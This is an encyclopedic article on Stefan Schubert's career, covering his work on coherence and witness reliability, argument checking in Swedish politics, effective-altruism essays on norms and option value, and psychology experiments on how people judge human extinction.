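# Stefan Schubert: career and work, from Swedish philosophy to the psychology of effective altruism

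## Doctoral work at Lund and campaigns for better argument in Swedish politics

Stefan Schubert is a Swedish researcher in philosophy and psychology. He began in formal epistemology, which uses probability theory to study knowledge and justified belief, and later moved to the psychology of moral judgement. Much of his work since 2014 concerns effective altruism, a movement and research field that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and to act on the answer. Some of this work deals with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

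Short biographies of Schubert list different employers because they date from different years. His doctoral project at Lund University ran from September 2007 to December 2011, and was followed by a postdoc in philosophy at the London School of Economics (LSE). He applied to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford in the autumn of 2015, as the postdoc was running out. He was still a researcher at the Centre in late 2017, when he recorded the interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Stefan Schubert on why it’s a bad idea to break the rules*. By its publication in March 2018, he had moved to the Social Behaviour and Ethics Lab, a moral psychology group at Oxford University. An undated biography, *Stefan Schubert*, gives the lab as his employer, so it must date from his time there; it lists a PhD in philosophy and an MA in political science. In June 2023 he introduced himself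 in his newsletter, *Stefan’s Substack*, as a researcher, once again at the LSE.

### Coherence as a sign of reliability

In his Lund dissertation, *Coherence and Reliability* (2011), Schubert asked whether agreement among testimonies shows that the witnesses are reliable. Philosophers had mostly asked whether it shows that the testimonies are true. Their interest came from the coherence theory of justification, which holds that the mutual support among our beliefs justifies them. Coherence is the degree to which a set of beliefs or testimonies fit together and support one another.

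In *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, Schubert and Olsson (2013) imagine a robbery trial in which one witness places the accused at the scene, another testifies that he owns the type of weapon used, and a third testifies that he deposited a large sum of money soon afterwards. The psychological research they review suggests that jurors build a story out of such evidence and favour the story that covers most of it and is most coherent. Schubert was interested in the separate question of whether jurors ought to reason this way.

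To treat it mathematically one needs a number for coherence. Tomoji Shogenji, the philosopher who later served as opponent at Schubert's defence in November 2011, had proposed one in 1999:

C(A1, …, An) = P(A1 and … and An) / (P(A1) × … × P(An))

The numerator is the probability that all the statements are true, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. Independent statements therefore score 1, statements that support one another score above 1, and statements that cannot all be true score 0. When two witnesses both assert A, the score is P(A)/P(A)², or 1/P(A), so the less probable A is, the higher the score.

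In this illustration with invented numbers, two witnesses who have not influenced each other both accuse a suspect. Each has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. A reliable witness tells the truth, while an unreliable one accuses the suspect with probability p whether or not the suspect is guilty. The prior probability that the suspect is guilty is also p. For example, p is 0.1 if a line-up has ten equally likely suspects and an unreliable witness points at one at random.

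| Prior probability of guilt (p) | Coherence (1/p) | Probability that each witness is reliable | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

If p = 0.1, each witness accuses a guilty suspect with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Only an unreliable witness can accuse an innocent suspect, which happens with probability 0.05. The probability that the suspect is guilty and both witnesses accuse him is 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.03025, and the probability that he is innocent and both accuse him is 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225. Given two accusations, the probability that he is guilty is therefore 0.03025 / 0.0325, or 93 per cent. The probability that a given witness is reliable and both accuse him is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.0275, so given two accusations, the probability that this witness is reliable is 0.0275 / 0.0325, or 85 per cent.

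A single accusation would have left the witness's reliability at 0.5, since reliable and unreliable witnesses accuse this suspect with the same probability, p. The whole increase comes from the agreement between the witnesses, because two people who are guessing will often both name an obvious suspect but seldom the same unlikely one.

Coherence and reliability both decrease down the table. The probability of guilt falls until p reaches one third and then rises, because a suspect who was probably guilty to begin with is still probably guilty after two mediocre witnesses have testified. The least coherent pair of testimonies is therefore the most likely to be true. Erik Olsson, a philosopher at Lund, had proved in 2005 that in two-witness cases of this kind, no measure of coherence guarantees that a higher score goes with a higher probability of truth, even when the witnesses' reliability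 stays fixed.

Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, suggested that people trust coherence because it leads to reliability, even if it does not lead to truth. They called a measure reliability conducive when a higher score implies a higher probability that the witnesses are reliable, and they tested the measures then in the literature on cases with two witnesses. A number of them failed, but Shogenji's passed, as did several generated by a recipe from Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs. Schubert (2012), in *Coherence reasoning and reliability*, extended the test to any finite number of witnesses giving equivalent reports. Only Shogenji's measure passed, and Schubert took this as an argument that it is a fruitful way of making the notion of coherence precise.

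The result does not extend to witnesses who report different things. In another 2012 paper, Schubert proved that no informative measure of coherence (one that does not give every set the same score) is reliability conducive in general. According to Schubert and Olsson, the proof compares three independent statements with three statements that support one another in pairs but cannot all be true.

In another invented example, each statement in the contradictory trio has a prior probability of 0.2, and any two have a 0.1 probability of being true together, against 0.04 if they were independent. Suppose that each witness, judged on his own testimony alone, has a 0.9 chance of being reliable. Hearing all three lowers that to 0.65, since at least one of them must be wrong. If the starting figure is 0.1, hearing all three raises it to 0.12, because two of the statements may well be true together.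 Three independent statements leave reliability unchanged in both cases. A measure is therefore wrong for trustworthy witnesses if it ranks the contradictory trio above the independent one, and wrong for untrustworthy witnesses if it ranks it below.

The link survives only in particular kinds of case. In 2013 Schubert and Olsson added one in which either all the witnesses are reliable or none is, as when every statement comes from the same person. The simplest version of this case also shows why Shogenji's formula keeps turning up. If the witnesses all know the truth and report it, the probability of hearing their testimonies is P(A1 and … and An). If they are all guessing, it is P(A1) × … × P(An). The first probability divided by the second is Shogenji's measure, which in this case is the factor by which the testimonies raise the odds that the witnesses are reliable.

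Schubert concluded in his dissertation that coherence is not generally reliability conducive, but that it is tied much more closely to reliability than to truth. He also examined testimonies about other witnesses' reliability and found a problem for the coherence theory itself, because a person already needs a firm grasp of her own reliability to estimate how coherent her beliefs are.

### Two disputes over the coherence papers

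In *Coherence, striking agreement, and reliability*, Michael Schippers (2014) argued that tracking reliability does not make Shogenji's measure a good account of coherence. He argued that only plain agreement should be called coherence, whereas Shogenji's formula measures *striking* agreement, which combines agreement with the specificity of what the witnesses agree on.

A rival measure that Olsson and David Glass had each proposed in 2002 shows the difference. It divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Every pair of testimonies in the table above scores 1 on this measure, because the two witnesses always agree completely and only the improbability of the accusation varies. Schippers concluded that the theorems no longer vindicate Shogenji's measure once the effect of coherence on reliability is separated from the effect of specificity.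 The theorems still hold, but they show only that something in Shogenji's formula tracks reliability, and a further argument is needed to show that it is coherence.

The other dispute was over whether coherence goes with truth. Jonah Schupbach had argued in 2008 that it does, on Shogenji's measure, if three things are held fixed: the product of the statements' prior probabilities, the probability of hearing the reports, and the reliability of the witnesses. Schubert replied in 2012 that these three conditions together also fix the degree of coherence, which would leave nothing to compare. His proof examined one case, in which two independent statements each have probability 0.5, so the probability that both are true is 0.25. If that joint probability is raised to 0.375, one of the three conditions no longer holds.

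Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, answered that a single failed case cannot establish a claim about all cases. He then *lowered* the same figure to 0.17 while keeping all three conditions intact. The arithmetic is correct, since prior probabilities of about 0.87 and 0.29 make this possible and their product is still 0.25. Schupbach calls Schubert's attempted proof "fallacious", which is accurate if it is read as a proof of the general claim.

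How much this matters depends on whether Schupbach's conditions are fair. Olsson would let a philosopher hold fixed only factors that are wholly separate from coherence, but the product of the priors is the denominator of Shogenji's formula for coherence. Schupbach replies by analogy that smoking affects what people eat, yet nobody would study diet and lung cancer without controlling for smoking. Schubert's impossibility theorem about reliability has its own proof, so the criticism doesn't affect it. His contrast between reliability and truth is less secure, because one way of linking coherence to truth is available again.

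Lund University's list of Schubert's publications, *Stefan Schubert (Former)*, runs to 2015 and includes no reply to Schupbach. By then Schubert was writing about the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner, techniques for overcoming bias, and the quality of Swedish opinion pieces.

### Checking arguments as well as facts

At the LSE, Schubert combined research with campaigning. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had always wondered what election debates would be like if politicians were truthful and said relevant things. Fact checkers were already looking for false statements, but politicians can mislead people without making any. So he started a blog in Swedish for what he called argument checking, which meant examining public arguments for fallacies and evasions as well as false claims.

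The blog was called DN Debatt-betyg, roughly "DN Debatt grades", after the opinion page of the daily *Dagens Nyheter*, where politicians, civil servants and other outside writers publish. In an article of the same name in the magazine *Ikaros*, Schubert (2015) described the project as a critical examination of opinion pieces. He deliberately chose a respected paper. In the 2018 interview, he said that everyone expects poor arguments in the tabloids but readers assume that what the highbrow papers print makes sense, and that he found glaring fallacies there too.

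Argument checking can find faults that fact checking misses. Suppose a minister writes that a job scheme is working because youth unemployment has fallen by two points since it began, and that its critics have never run a company. A fact checker only checks whether the two-point figure is right. An argument checker asks whether unemployment was already falling before the scheme started, and whether it fell just as much among young people the scheme left out. The argument checker also marks the minister down for the remark about the critics, which is irrelevant to whether the scheme works, and for avoiding their main objection, if they had one.

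This is harder than fact checking and more open to dispute. A figure can be checked against official statistics, but two competent readers can disagree over whether a writer has evaded an objection, so the method depends more on the checker's fairness. A friend at the LSE told Schubert that the work suited him perfectly because he was so "judge-y", and he conceded that there was some truth in this.

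Schubert said the blog got "some traction" in Sweden. He had hoped for more readers, but took comfort in the interest of people at "the very top", meaning those who write opinion pieces for newspapers. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted the whole strategy and asked how much voters care about such checks and whether reading them would change anyone's mind. Schubert called the doubt fair and suggested concentrating on influential writers and getting them to see how careful one has to be to reach the truth.

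That answer concedes a lot. If voters do not punish bad arguments, politicians have little reason to avoid them, and argument checking becomes a way to train a few conscientious writers. Schubert offered no figures for readership or for changes in anyone's writing, so the only evidence for even this smaller success is his own impression.

Researchers on disinformation now also use the name "argument-checking". In *Developing a procedure for argument-checking*, Plug and Wagemans (2025) set out to turn it into a method, and *Narrative monitoring and argument-checking* (2026) recommends it as a complement to fact-checking. The 2026 commentary opens with the floods in Spain in October 2024, when social media posts falsely claimed that hundreds of bodies were trapped in a flooded car park in Valencia. The story kept spreading even after videos showed that the premises had been evacuated. This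 gives some support to Schubert's assumption that correcting single claims is not enough. It also gives some support to Wiblin's doubt, because people who still believe a story after video evidence against it may not abandon it when someone points out a fallacy.

### The policy network and the bias test

Schubert's other Swedish project was a network for evidence-based policy, which he modelled on groups in the United States and Britain. Its members wanted governments to choose measures based on the best available evidence of their effects. Karim Jebari (2016), one of its initiators, dates the network to the spring of 2015 in *Vad är evidensbaserad policy?* ("What is evidence-based policy?"). He recalls that its opinion piece in DN Debatt had a large impact and was often misunderstood. His article gives his own views rather than those of the whole network, but it is the fullest defence of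 the idea to come out of that debate.

Some critics had called the proposal trivial, since everybody is in favour of evidence. Jebari replied with an example from Swedish schools. The government and the opposition had agreed to introduce grades from the fourth year "on trial", in schools that volunteered. Schools that volunteer differ from those that don't, so the trial would yield almost no usable evidence. Introducing the grades everywhere at once would be no better, because it would leave no schools for comparison. Jebari wanted reforms to be designed as experiments from the start, with participants chosen at random where possible. Few governments do this, so the proposal is not trivial.

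The charge of technocracy is harder to answer. The philosopher Martin Peterson had objected in DN Debatt that it is important for politicians to be able to make bad decisions. Jebari found it unclear why that should matter. He added that the network's approach gives experts very little authority, because it starts from the premise that social science is weak and gives more weight to the results of trials than to the judgement of specialists. He argued that who decides is a separate question from how they should decide. Yet he conceded that a politician who believes in allergy to electricity, and makes policy accordingly, acts against the principle. He left open what anyone should do about it, which is the question that Peterson's objection raises.

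Jebari responded more carefully to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who warns against overconfidence in randomised trials. A trial shows that a measure worked in one place, but applying the result elsewhere requires a theory of why it worked. Jebari accepted this and admitted a tension in his position, since he ranked theory low as evidence of effects but still needed it to generalise.

The network's members also wanted politicians to separate values from facts. Jebari complained that Swedish politicians who favour private or public ownership on principle present their preference as a cure for every practical problem. Schubert's third project, the Political Bias Test, tried to measure that habit in individuals. He built it with Spencer Greenberg, who runs Clearer Thinking, a website that offers tests and tools for better reasoning. Outlets including the Bangor Daily News (2015) covered the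 test that September.

Schubert explained how the test works in *How politically biased are you?*, an interview with the Institute for Futures Studies, the Swedish institute where he was then an affiliated researcher. The test opens with a few questions about political opinions, followed by eighteen multiple-choice factual questions on the economy, the environment, crime and immigration. Some of the correct answers are awkward for one political side or the other. People get a high bias score if they do well when the truth suits their side and badly when it does not. Ignorance alone should produce errors in both directions, so the test reports knowledge and bias separately.

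Schubert argued that the test was needed because information alone does not cure bias. Many climate sceptics, he said, know much more about the climate than people who have the right view of it. People who do not know an answer tend to guess in line with their opinions, but they do so less when they are paid for correct answers. This suggests that some of the bias is laziness and that effort can reduce it. He mainly hoped to start a discussion of the problem. He attributed the complaints he received, mostly from people with extreme views, to the "bias blind spot", the tendency to notice bias in others and miss one's own.

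That explanation is a little too convenient, because it treats any objection to the test as further evidence of bias, and some objections are sound. The test has eighteen questions across four areas, and four or five questions are too few for a reliable score in each area. A person who has read only one side's newspapers may also make one-sided errors without wanting to believe them. Clearer Thinking's *How to think rationally about your political views* (2024) still offered the test in February 2024, with a warning that its estimate may be less reliable for people outside the United States. Schubert had considered a Swedish version.

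Schubert kept pursuing the concern behind these projects after they ended. In *The most basic rationality techniques are often neglected*, Schubert (2021) observed that people discussing how to become more rational focus on sophisticated techniques and neglect simple rules, such as not believing things without evidence and not making irrelevant personal attacks. He had used such rules to check other people's articles, and here he applied them to one's own thinking. In June 2024 he wrote about "epistemic discipline", which he defined as "doing the most basic legwork of good thinking" and which he believes people underrate. Another post that month discussed the academic debate about misinformation under the title "Claims, arguments, and misinformation", the same pairing the blog had started from. In July he asked his readers what to call his way of criticising arguments.

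Much of Schubert's motivation for the Swedish campaigns came from effective altruism. He came across it in 2014 through LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and attended the EA Summit that summer. He told Wiblin and Harris that he liked the concept but had not yet grasped that the people involved also had many specific ideas about how to do good. So he asked himself what he could contribute with his training in epistemology and interest in politics, and decided to work on improving political argument.

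## Work at the Centre for Effective Altruism on norms and priorities

Schubert had been at the Centre for Effective Altruism for nearly two years when he recorded the interview with Wiblin, so he must have started around the turn of 2015–16. He told Wiblin and Harris that he began by working on policy at the Global Priorities Project because of his background in policy. The interview has little on that work because, when Wiblin asked what he had tried to do, they returned to discussing argument checking.

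Schubert's thinking from these years is easier to follow in the articles he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum between March and May 2017. In them, he discusses how a movement that wants to do good should behave when it cannot foresee most of the consequences of its actions.

### The cost of one member's lie

Many effective altruists are consequentialists, who judge acts and rules only by their outcomes. They may conclude that they should break a social norm whenever this seems to do more good than harm. In *Considering Considerateness*, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argued that such calculations tend to leave out large harms.

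Suppose a fundraiser exaggerates how effective a charity is. She is likely to underestimate the trust she loses, because she can count the extra donations but not the people who later trust her less. Schubert told Wiblin that consequentialists had made this point for ages, and that he and his co-authors had added the effect of belonging to a community. If the fundraiser belongs to one, outsiders who catch her lying will also trust its other members less, and the members will trust one another less.

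Wiblin restated the argument with a movement of 10 people and one of 100. The lie brings in the same amount of money in both, but in the larger movement it damages trust in ten times as many people. If, to use invented figures, the lie raised £1,000 and cost each member £30 in lost support, the movement of 10 would gain £700 overall, the movement of 100 would lose £2,000, and any movement with 34 or more members would lose money.

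Schubert agreed that this was broadly the claim. The claim assumes that each member loses the same amount however large the movement is, which is doubtful. One known liar among 10 people is stronger evidence about the other nine than one among 100 is about the other 99. If the loss per member falls from £30 to £3 as the movement grows from 10 to 100 members, the total loss stays at £300. The argument is strongest when outsiders judge all members by a shared name, for example after a newspaper story about a dishonest effective altruist.

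*The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, a companion piece from a fellowship at the Centre, compares norms to a clean water supply. Each person has a reason to dump a little rubbish in it, and together they ruin it. Unlike the polluter, an altruist cares about other people's projects and so already has a reason to hold back, but she does not notice the damage.

Schubert thought honesty was especially important when organisations describe how much they achieve and how sure they are of it. He wanted effective altruists to develop their own norms for such claims and perhaps demand more evidence than people normally do. He recommended following the surrounding society's norms in everyday matters, because inventing new ones and persuading people to follow them takes a lot of work.

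Wiblin described a conflict between honesty and kindness that arises when people ask him how to improve a project he thinks they should abandon. Schubert answered that honesty should mostly take priority, since keeping quiet to spare someone's feelings is slightly dishonest, and the truth may serve that person's long-term interests. He also had regrets about the paper's title, because readers thought it meant that people should be nice, when he and his co-authors had meant that people should follow norms. The paper's definition, which Giving Compass reprinted, added to the misunderstanding. It describes considerate people as "notably guided by how they would like to be treated", where "they" are the people on the receiving end. Under that definition, being considerate could mean encouraging someone with a failing project, since they may well want encouragement.

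Another hard case is the busy person who refuses favours. Schubert's example was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, who could spend much of his time writing letters of recommendation. Schubert thought Bostrom would be right not to, and that refusing would not even be inconsiderate, because he would be weighing the considerations accurately. Wiblin pointed out that others could take this as permission for the most effective people to be rude, and Schubert replied that he was not defending rudeness.

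The exception can be abused, because anyone can decide that her own time is too valuable for favours. But an open refusal deceives nobody, so it damages trust much less than a lie. A reader of the forum post by Schubert and colleagues had the opposite worry, that if considerate people never bother important people, only inconsiderate ones will contact them. The reader proposed that people ask once or twice and make it easy to refuse, and that the person they ask reply politely and be honest about how much time she has.

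### Decisions that are hard to undo

A reputation for integrity is also one of three examples in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), which Schubert wrote with Ben Garfinkel. Such a reputation is easier to destroy than to rebuild. Similarly, a movement can ally itself with a political party at any time but will struggle to become apolitical again, and a small movement can grow more easily than a large one can shrink without serious damage.

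Schubert and Garfinkel define option value as "the expected value of having this choice available". For example, someone who may never visit Sequoia National Park can still have a reason to pay a tax for its upkeep, because she might want to go one day. They define the reversibility of a decision as one divided by the direct cost of going back.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that growing large is equally likely to turn out 100 units better than staying small or 60 units worse. If growth is permanent, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so it looks worthwhile. If the movement could shrink again as soon as it discovered its mistake, losing only 10 units, the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45. If research could settle the question in advance, the movement would grow only in the good case, and the expected value would be 50 minus the value lost to the research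 and the delay. So it can be right to postpone a permanent step even when its expected value is positive. If the movement already knows which option is better, or has no way of finding out, reversibility doesn't matter.

Schubert and Garfinkel also used the idea to predict what happens to social movements. If a movement repeatedly has the chance to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum, the movement will almost certainly take it eventually. With a 2 per cent chance each year, the probability is 64 per cent after 50 years and 87 per cent after 100. A movement can avoid this only if it keeps lowering the yearly risk, for example by strengthening its rules as it ages. Norms of honesty are particularly vulnerable because a few members can ruin the reputation of all the others without their consent.

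Readers of the forum version of *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* complained that nobody disagreed with it and that its title was close to a tautology. One reply was that such articles help newcomers catch up and give later work a solid foundation. The complaint about the title is fair, but the article also explains when reversibility matters, which is far from obvious. Another reader found the warning about politics timely, because well-known effective altruists had recently put a lot of effort into Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and into preventing Brexit. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, still reported hearing such arguments fairly often and judged the 2017 article more useful than the new post.

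Another comment was that the argument counts against taking sides on heated questions but not against quieter political work, such as evidence-based policy or better forecasting in government. In the interview, Schubert similarly favoured giving politicians expert advice on important questions but was wary of party politics, partly because so many people already work on the main partisan issues. He had also noticed that usually reasonable people become less so when politics comes up. He had once feared that effective altruism would turn into a fairly traditional progressive movement with poor standards of reasoning, but he thought this risk had mostly passed.

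Wiblin then asked about an individual young person who wanted to run for office. Schubert was not necessarily opposed, as long as it did not make the careers organisation advising her look partisan. He added that party politics might be right for the movement in five years, if it had built a strong enough culture by then. This fits the argument about option value, which supports waiting rather than a permanent ban.

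### Cause-neutrality and two ideas people confuse with it

Effective altruists use "cause-neutrality" to mean a willingness to change which problem they work on, which gives the movement considerable option value. Schubert thought they often used the term for other things as well. In *Understanding cause neutrality*, a talk based on his March 2017 article, he defined it as choosing causes based on impartial estimates of impact. He distinguished it from cause-divergence (working on several causes) and cause-agnosticism (being unsure which cause is best).

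A donor might compare many causes without favouring any, conclude with confidence that malaria prevention does the most good, and give all her money to it. She is cause-neutral, provided she would switch if the evidence changed, but she is neither divergent nor agnostic. Her neighbour gives to a cancer charity because his mother had cancer, to a dog shelter because he likes dogs, and to his old school. He is divergent but not neutral. If he also has no idea which of the three does the most good, he is agnostic as well, but still not neutral.

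The distinction matters because people who confuse the terms may think that a cause-neutral movement has to support many causes. Schubert told Wiblin that such a movement could in principle put all its resources into one cause, and he found it "not implausible" that effective altruism should narrow its range. Some members had expected to discover a "Cause X", an unknown problem more important than any on the current list, but the number of causes had not grown that fast.

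Wiblin replied that if someone felt sure which cause was best, he would suspect overconfidence or an old attachment. Schubert agreed that this was a fair point, but said that there is a continuum, and that a person can think one cause is probably the best while remaining open to changing her mind. Under his definitions, a confident person can be neutral, but they give no way to tell her apart from someone who has merely found reasons for the cause she liked from the start.

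### Deference and over-optimism

One remedy for overconfidence is to give more weight to other people's judgement. Schubert said in the interview that he broadly agreed with Greg Lewis, who had defended this kind of modesty in an online debate. He liked a distinction from that debate between impressions, which rest on the evidence a person has seen herself, and beliefs, which she holds after taking other people's views into account. A doctor might have the impression that a drug works but believe it does not, because most specialists disagree with her. She can tell people her impression, so they learn what she has seen, but she should act on her belief.

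Schubert admitted that he did not live up to this. He also made an exception for opponents who argue emotively and do not address the position they are attacking, and gave some professors' articles about AI as examples. The exception is reasonable, since a bad argument is weak evidence for its conclusion. But people judge for themselves whether their opponents are being reasonable, so the exception allows some of the overconfidence to return. Schubert returned to the subject in an October 2023 newsletter post on "underdeference and underengagement".

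He acknowledged several errors he had made since 2014. He had expected more from institutional reform and from broad policy change, the area of his Swedish campaigns. He wondered whether the movement had put too much of its effort into existential risk to make progress elsewhere, but thought the larger reason was probably that such change is harder than it looks. He had also wrongly predicted that many more effective altruist organisations would appear, and wrongly assumed that everyone else would find the idea of effective altruism as obvious as he did.

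He thought the movement was still too slow to close projects. A company that nobody buys from goes bankrupt, but a charity that achieves little may carry on for years because its failure is less visible.

### From norms to virtues

After moving to the Oxford psychology lab, Schubert began studying the character traits people need to do good effectively. He concentrated on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally.

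Psychologists tend to associate utilitarianism with a willingness to harm some people for the greater good and with equal concern for everyone. Schubert argued in *The Utilitarian Truth-Seeker* that these traits help explain why people accept utilitarianism, but that other traits may matter more for applying it. To find out how to do the most good, utilitarians have to compare things as different as education and malaria prevention, and estimate effects on distant people and future generations. They will get this wrong if they are vain, stubborn or attached to a favourite theory. They therefore need to be honest truth-seekers far more often than they need to be willing to kill one person to save five.

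A critic commented that followers of Kant and Aristotle must also seek difficult truths, about their own motives or about what makes a human life go well, and that every plausible moral theory includes a duty to help others. This is a good objection to any suggestion that only utilitarians need the virtue of truth-seeking. It is weaker against Schubert's main point, that utilitarians must look for the *best* way to help. Someone with a more limited duty to help can stop looking once she has found a good way.

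Schubert and Caviola (2023), in *Virtues for real-world utilitarians*, extended this to six virtues. They selected traits that would greatly increase a person's impact and that people can realistically acquire. Truth-seeking and effectiveness-focus concern finding and then choosing the most effective ways to help. Moral expansiveness means caring about distant beneficiaries, including future people and animals. The others are moderate altruism, collaborativeness and determination, the habit of persistently acting on one's principles.

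Utilitarianism seems to require people to give away almost everything, so the word "moderate" is surprising. In the online essay *Virtues for real world utilitarians*, Schubert and Caviola compare that demand to a 100 per cent marginal tax rate, which may weaken the motive to earn, and warn that such a demand could cause burnout and put others off. They also say the best charities are at least a hundred times as effective as a typical one. If so, a donor who raises her giving from 10 to 90 per cent of her income does 9 times as much good, while one who moves the same donation from a typical charity to one of the best does at least 100 times as much.

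The six virtues do not include readiness to do harm. Schubert and Caviola argue that cases in which killing one person saves many are rare in real life, and that more realistic harms, such as stealing for the poor or lying about a charity's effectiveness, usually backfire. Such acts, they say, force other people to take burdensome precautions and damage utilitarians' reputation, which makes it harder for utilitarians to do good. This applies the earlier argument about considerateness to utilitarians in general. *Naive vs prudent utilitarianism* cites their argument to support distinguishing naive utilitarians, who break norms whenever they calculate that the immediate effects favour it, from prudent ones, who follow the same norms of cooperation as everyone else.

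The argument does not rule out a lie that nobody will discover. A utilitarian can reply that people are bad at recognising such cases, especially when they want the money, and that a firm habit of honesty will serve her better than calculating case by case. A commenter on the post announcing *Virtues for real world utilitarians* was reminded of the philosopher R. M. Hare, who separated the intuitive rules people should live by from the critical thinking that justifies them. The person who posted the essay agreed that the six virtues could fit on Hare's intuitive level.

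Another commenter, on the August 2021 forum post of *Virtues for real world utilitarians*, thought that kindness should come first. The commenter argued that small daily acts of kindness are easy to practise and make the other virtues easier to acquire. Schubert and Caviola also tell utilitarians to be kind, but they consider kindness an ordinary virtue, and their list includes only virtues that common sense neglects. Whether practising kindness makes people more impartial or more effective is an empirical question, and the commenter offered only anecdotal evidence.

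Schubert and Caviola's own argument has a similar gap. They often cite the effective altruism community as proof that people can acquire these virtues. But people choose to join that community, and many may have been unusually impartial or persistent beforehand, so it cannot show how much an ordinary person could change. When a reader asked about the purpose of the 2021 paper, Schubert said he hoped to advise people who already believed in utilitarianism and to improve the theory's image. He added that he and Caviola were in the early stages of an empirical project on the psychology of the virtues.

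## Experiments at Oxford on human extinction and charitable giving

Schubert joined the Social Behaviour and Ethics Lab in late 2017 or early 2018. Its leader, Nadira Faber, is an experimental social psychologist who studies cooperation and helping. She became a principal investigator at Oxford in mid-2015, according to the University of Oxford's *Nadira Faber*. She is now a full professor at the University of Bremen, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dr Nadira Faber*.

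Schubert's closest collaborator at Oxford was Lucius Caviola, then a doctoral student. Caviola had co-founded and directed the Effective Altruism Foundation, so both men were studying how the public responds to ideas they promoted. Psychologists in that position can easily write questions that favour their own side. Schubert and Caviola registered the designs of their two largest extinction studies in advance and published the data, which limits this risk, but the wording of a question can still bias the answers.

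The philosopher Guy Kahane and Schubert share only one paper in Caviola's list of publications, *Humans First* (2022), which they wrote with Caviola and Faber about why people value animals less than humans. Kahane was not an author of the extinction studies, but their participants filled in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire from a paper on which he was first author.

### Parfit's question

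In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference in badness is greater between peace and the first war or between the two wars. He expected most people to say the former, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the death of everyone destroys humanity's future. Schubert (2018) pointed out in *Psychology of Existential Risk* that Parfit's expectation about other people is a psychological hypothesis, so an experiment can test it.

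Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, ran that experiment with a few changes. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", since peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify the cause of the catastrophe. They also lowered the smaller death toll to 80 per cent to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths therefore finds the gap between no catastrophe and 80 per cent four times as large as the gap between 80 and 100 per cent. But if humanity would recover fully from the smaller catastrophe, and losing a future life is as bad as a death, the second gap is larger as long as the lost future contains more than 4.8 billion people, which is fewer than are alive today. Nick Bostrom's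 conservative estimate of humanity's potential is 10 million billion lives. Anyone who gives future people full weight, and expects their lives to be good, will therefore agree with Parfit on almost any forecast.

In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. Respondents gave an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale for how strongly they felt it needs to be prevented. They also rated work against extinction as somewhat more important to fund than areas such as education and health care.

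In the main study, 1,251 British participants each received one of five versions of Parfit's question at random. They first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and the 100 per cent catastrophe last then said which gap was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the gap between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The control version described only the three outcomes. In another version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Schubert and colleagues expected both changes to make immediate suffering weigh less in participants' judgments. In a fourth version, they asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future if it went extinct. In the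 "utopia" version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct, even if it first had to recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe.

The team repeated the study with 855 Americans. They then gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

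| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people believe. Each variation raised the share above that in the control version, although the rise for sterilisation was not statistically significant in the United States. The abstract reports 2,507 participants from the two general publics and the students, but the samples described in the paper add up to 2,485.

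The shares exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes differently: 22 per cent of the British participants who got the long-term reminder and a third of the students who got the control version. Among all British participants, the share is 19 per cent in the control version, 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent in the utopia version, so the exclusions do not create the pattern.

### Settled values or a failure to think

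Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the victims' immediate suffering and neglect the long-term consequences. They suggested that the answers might not reflect people's considered views, and that thinking more might bring them closer to Parfit's view. Matthew Warren, who reported the study for the British Psychological Society, also wrote that reflection might help people overcome cognitive biases.

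The long-term reminder is the best evidence for this. Participants could have worked out almost everything in it for themselves, yet in both countries it doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people had apparently not thought about the future until reminded of it. But the researchers put "the long-term consequences" in bold type and did not ask anyone to remember the victims, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A fairer test would have drawn attention to both the victims and the long-term consequences.

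Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This fits the same conclusion, but people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways. The answers of people who prioritize existential risk are weaker evidence about reflection, because many of them had probably already encountered Parfit's argument. Their answers do show that the question measures a view that people act on.

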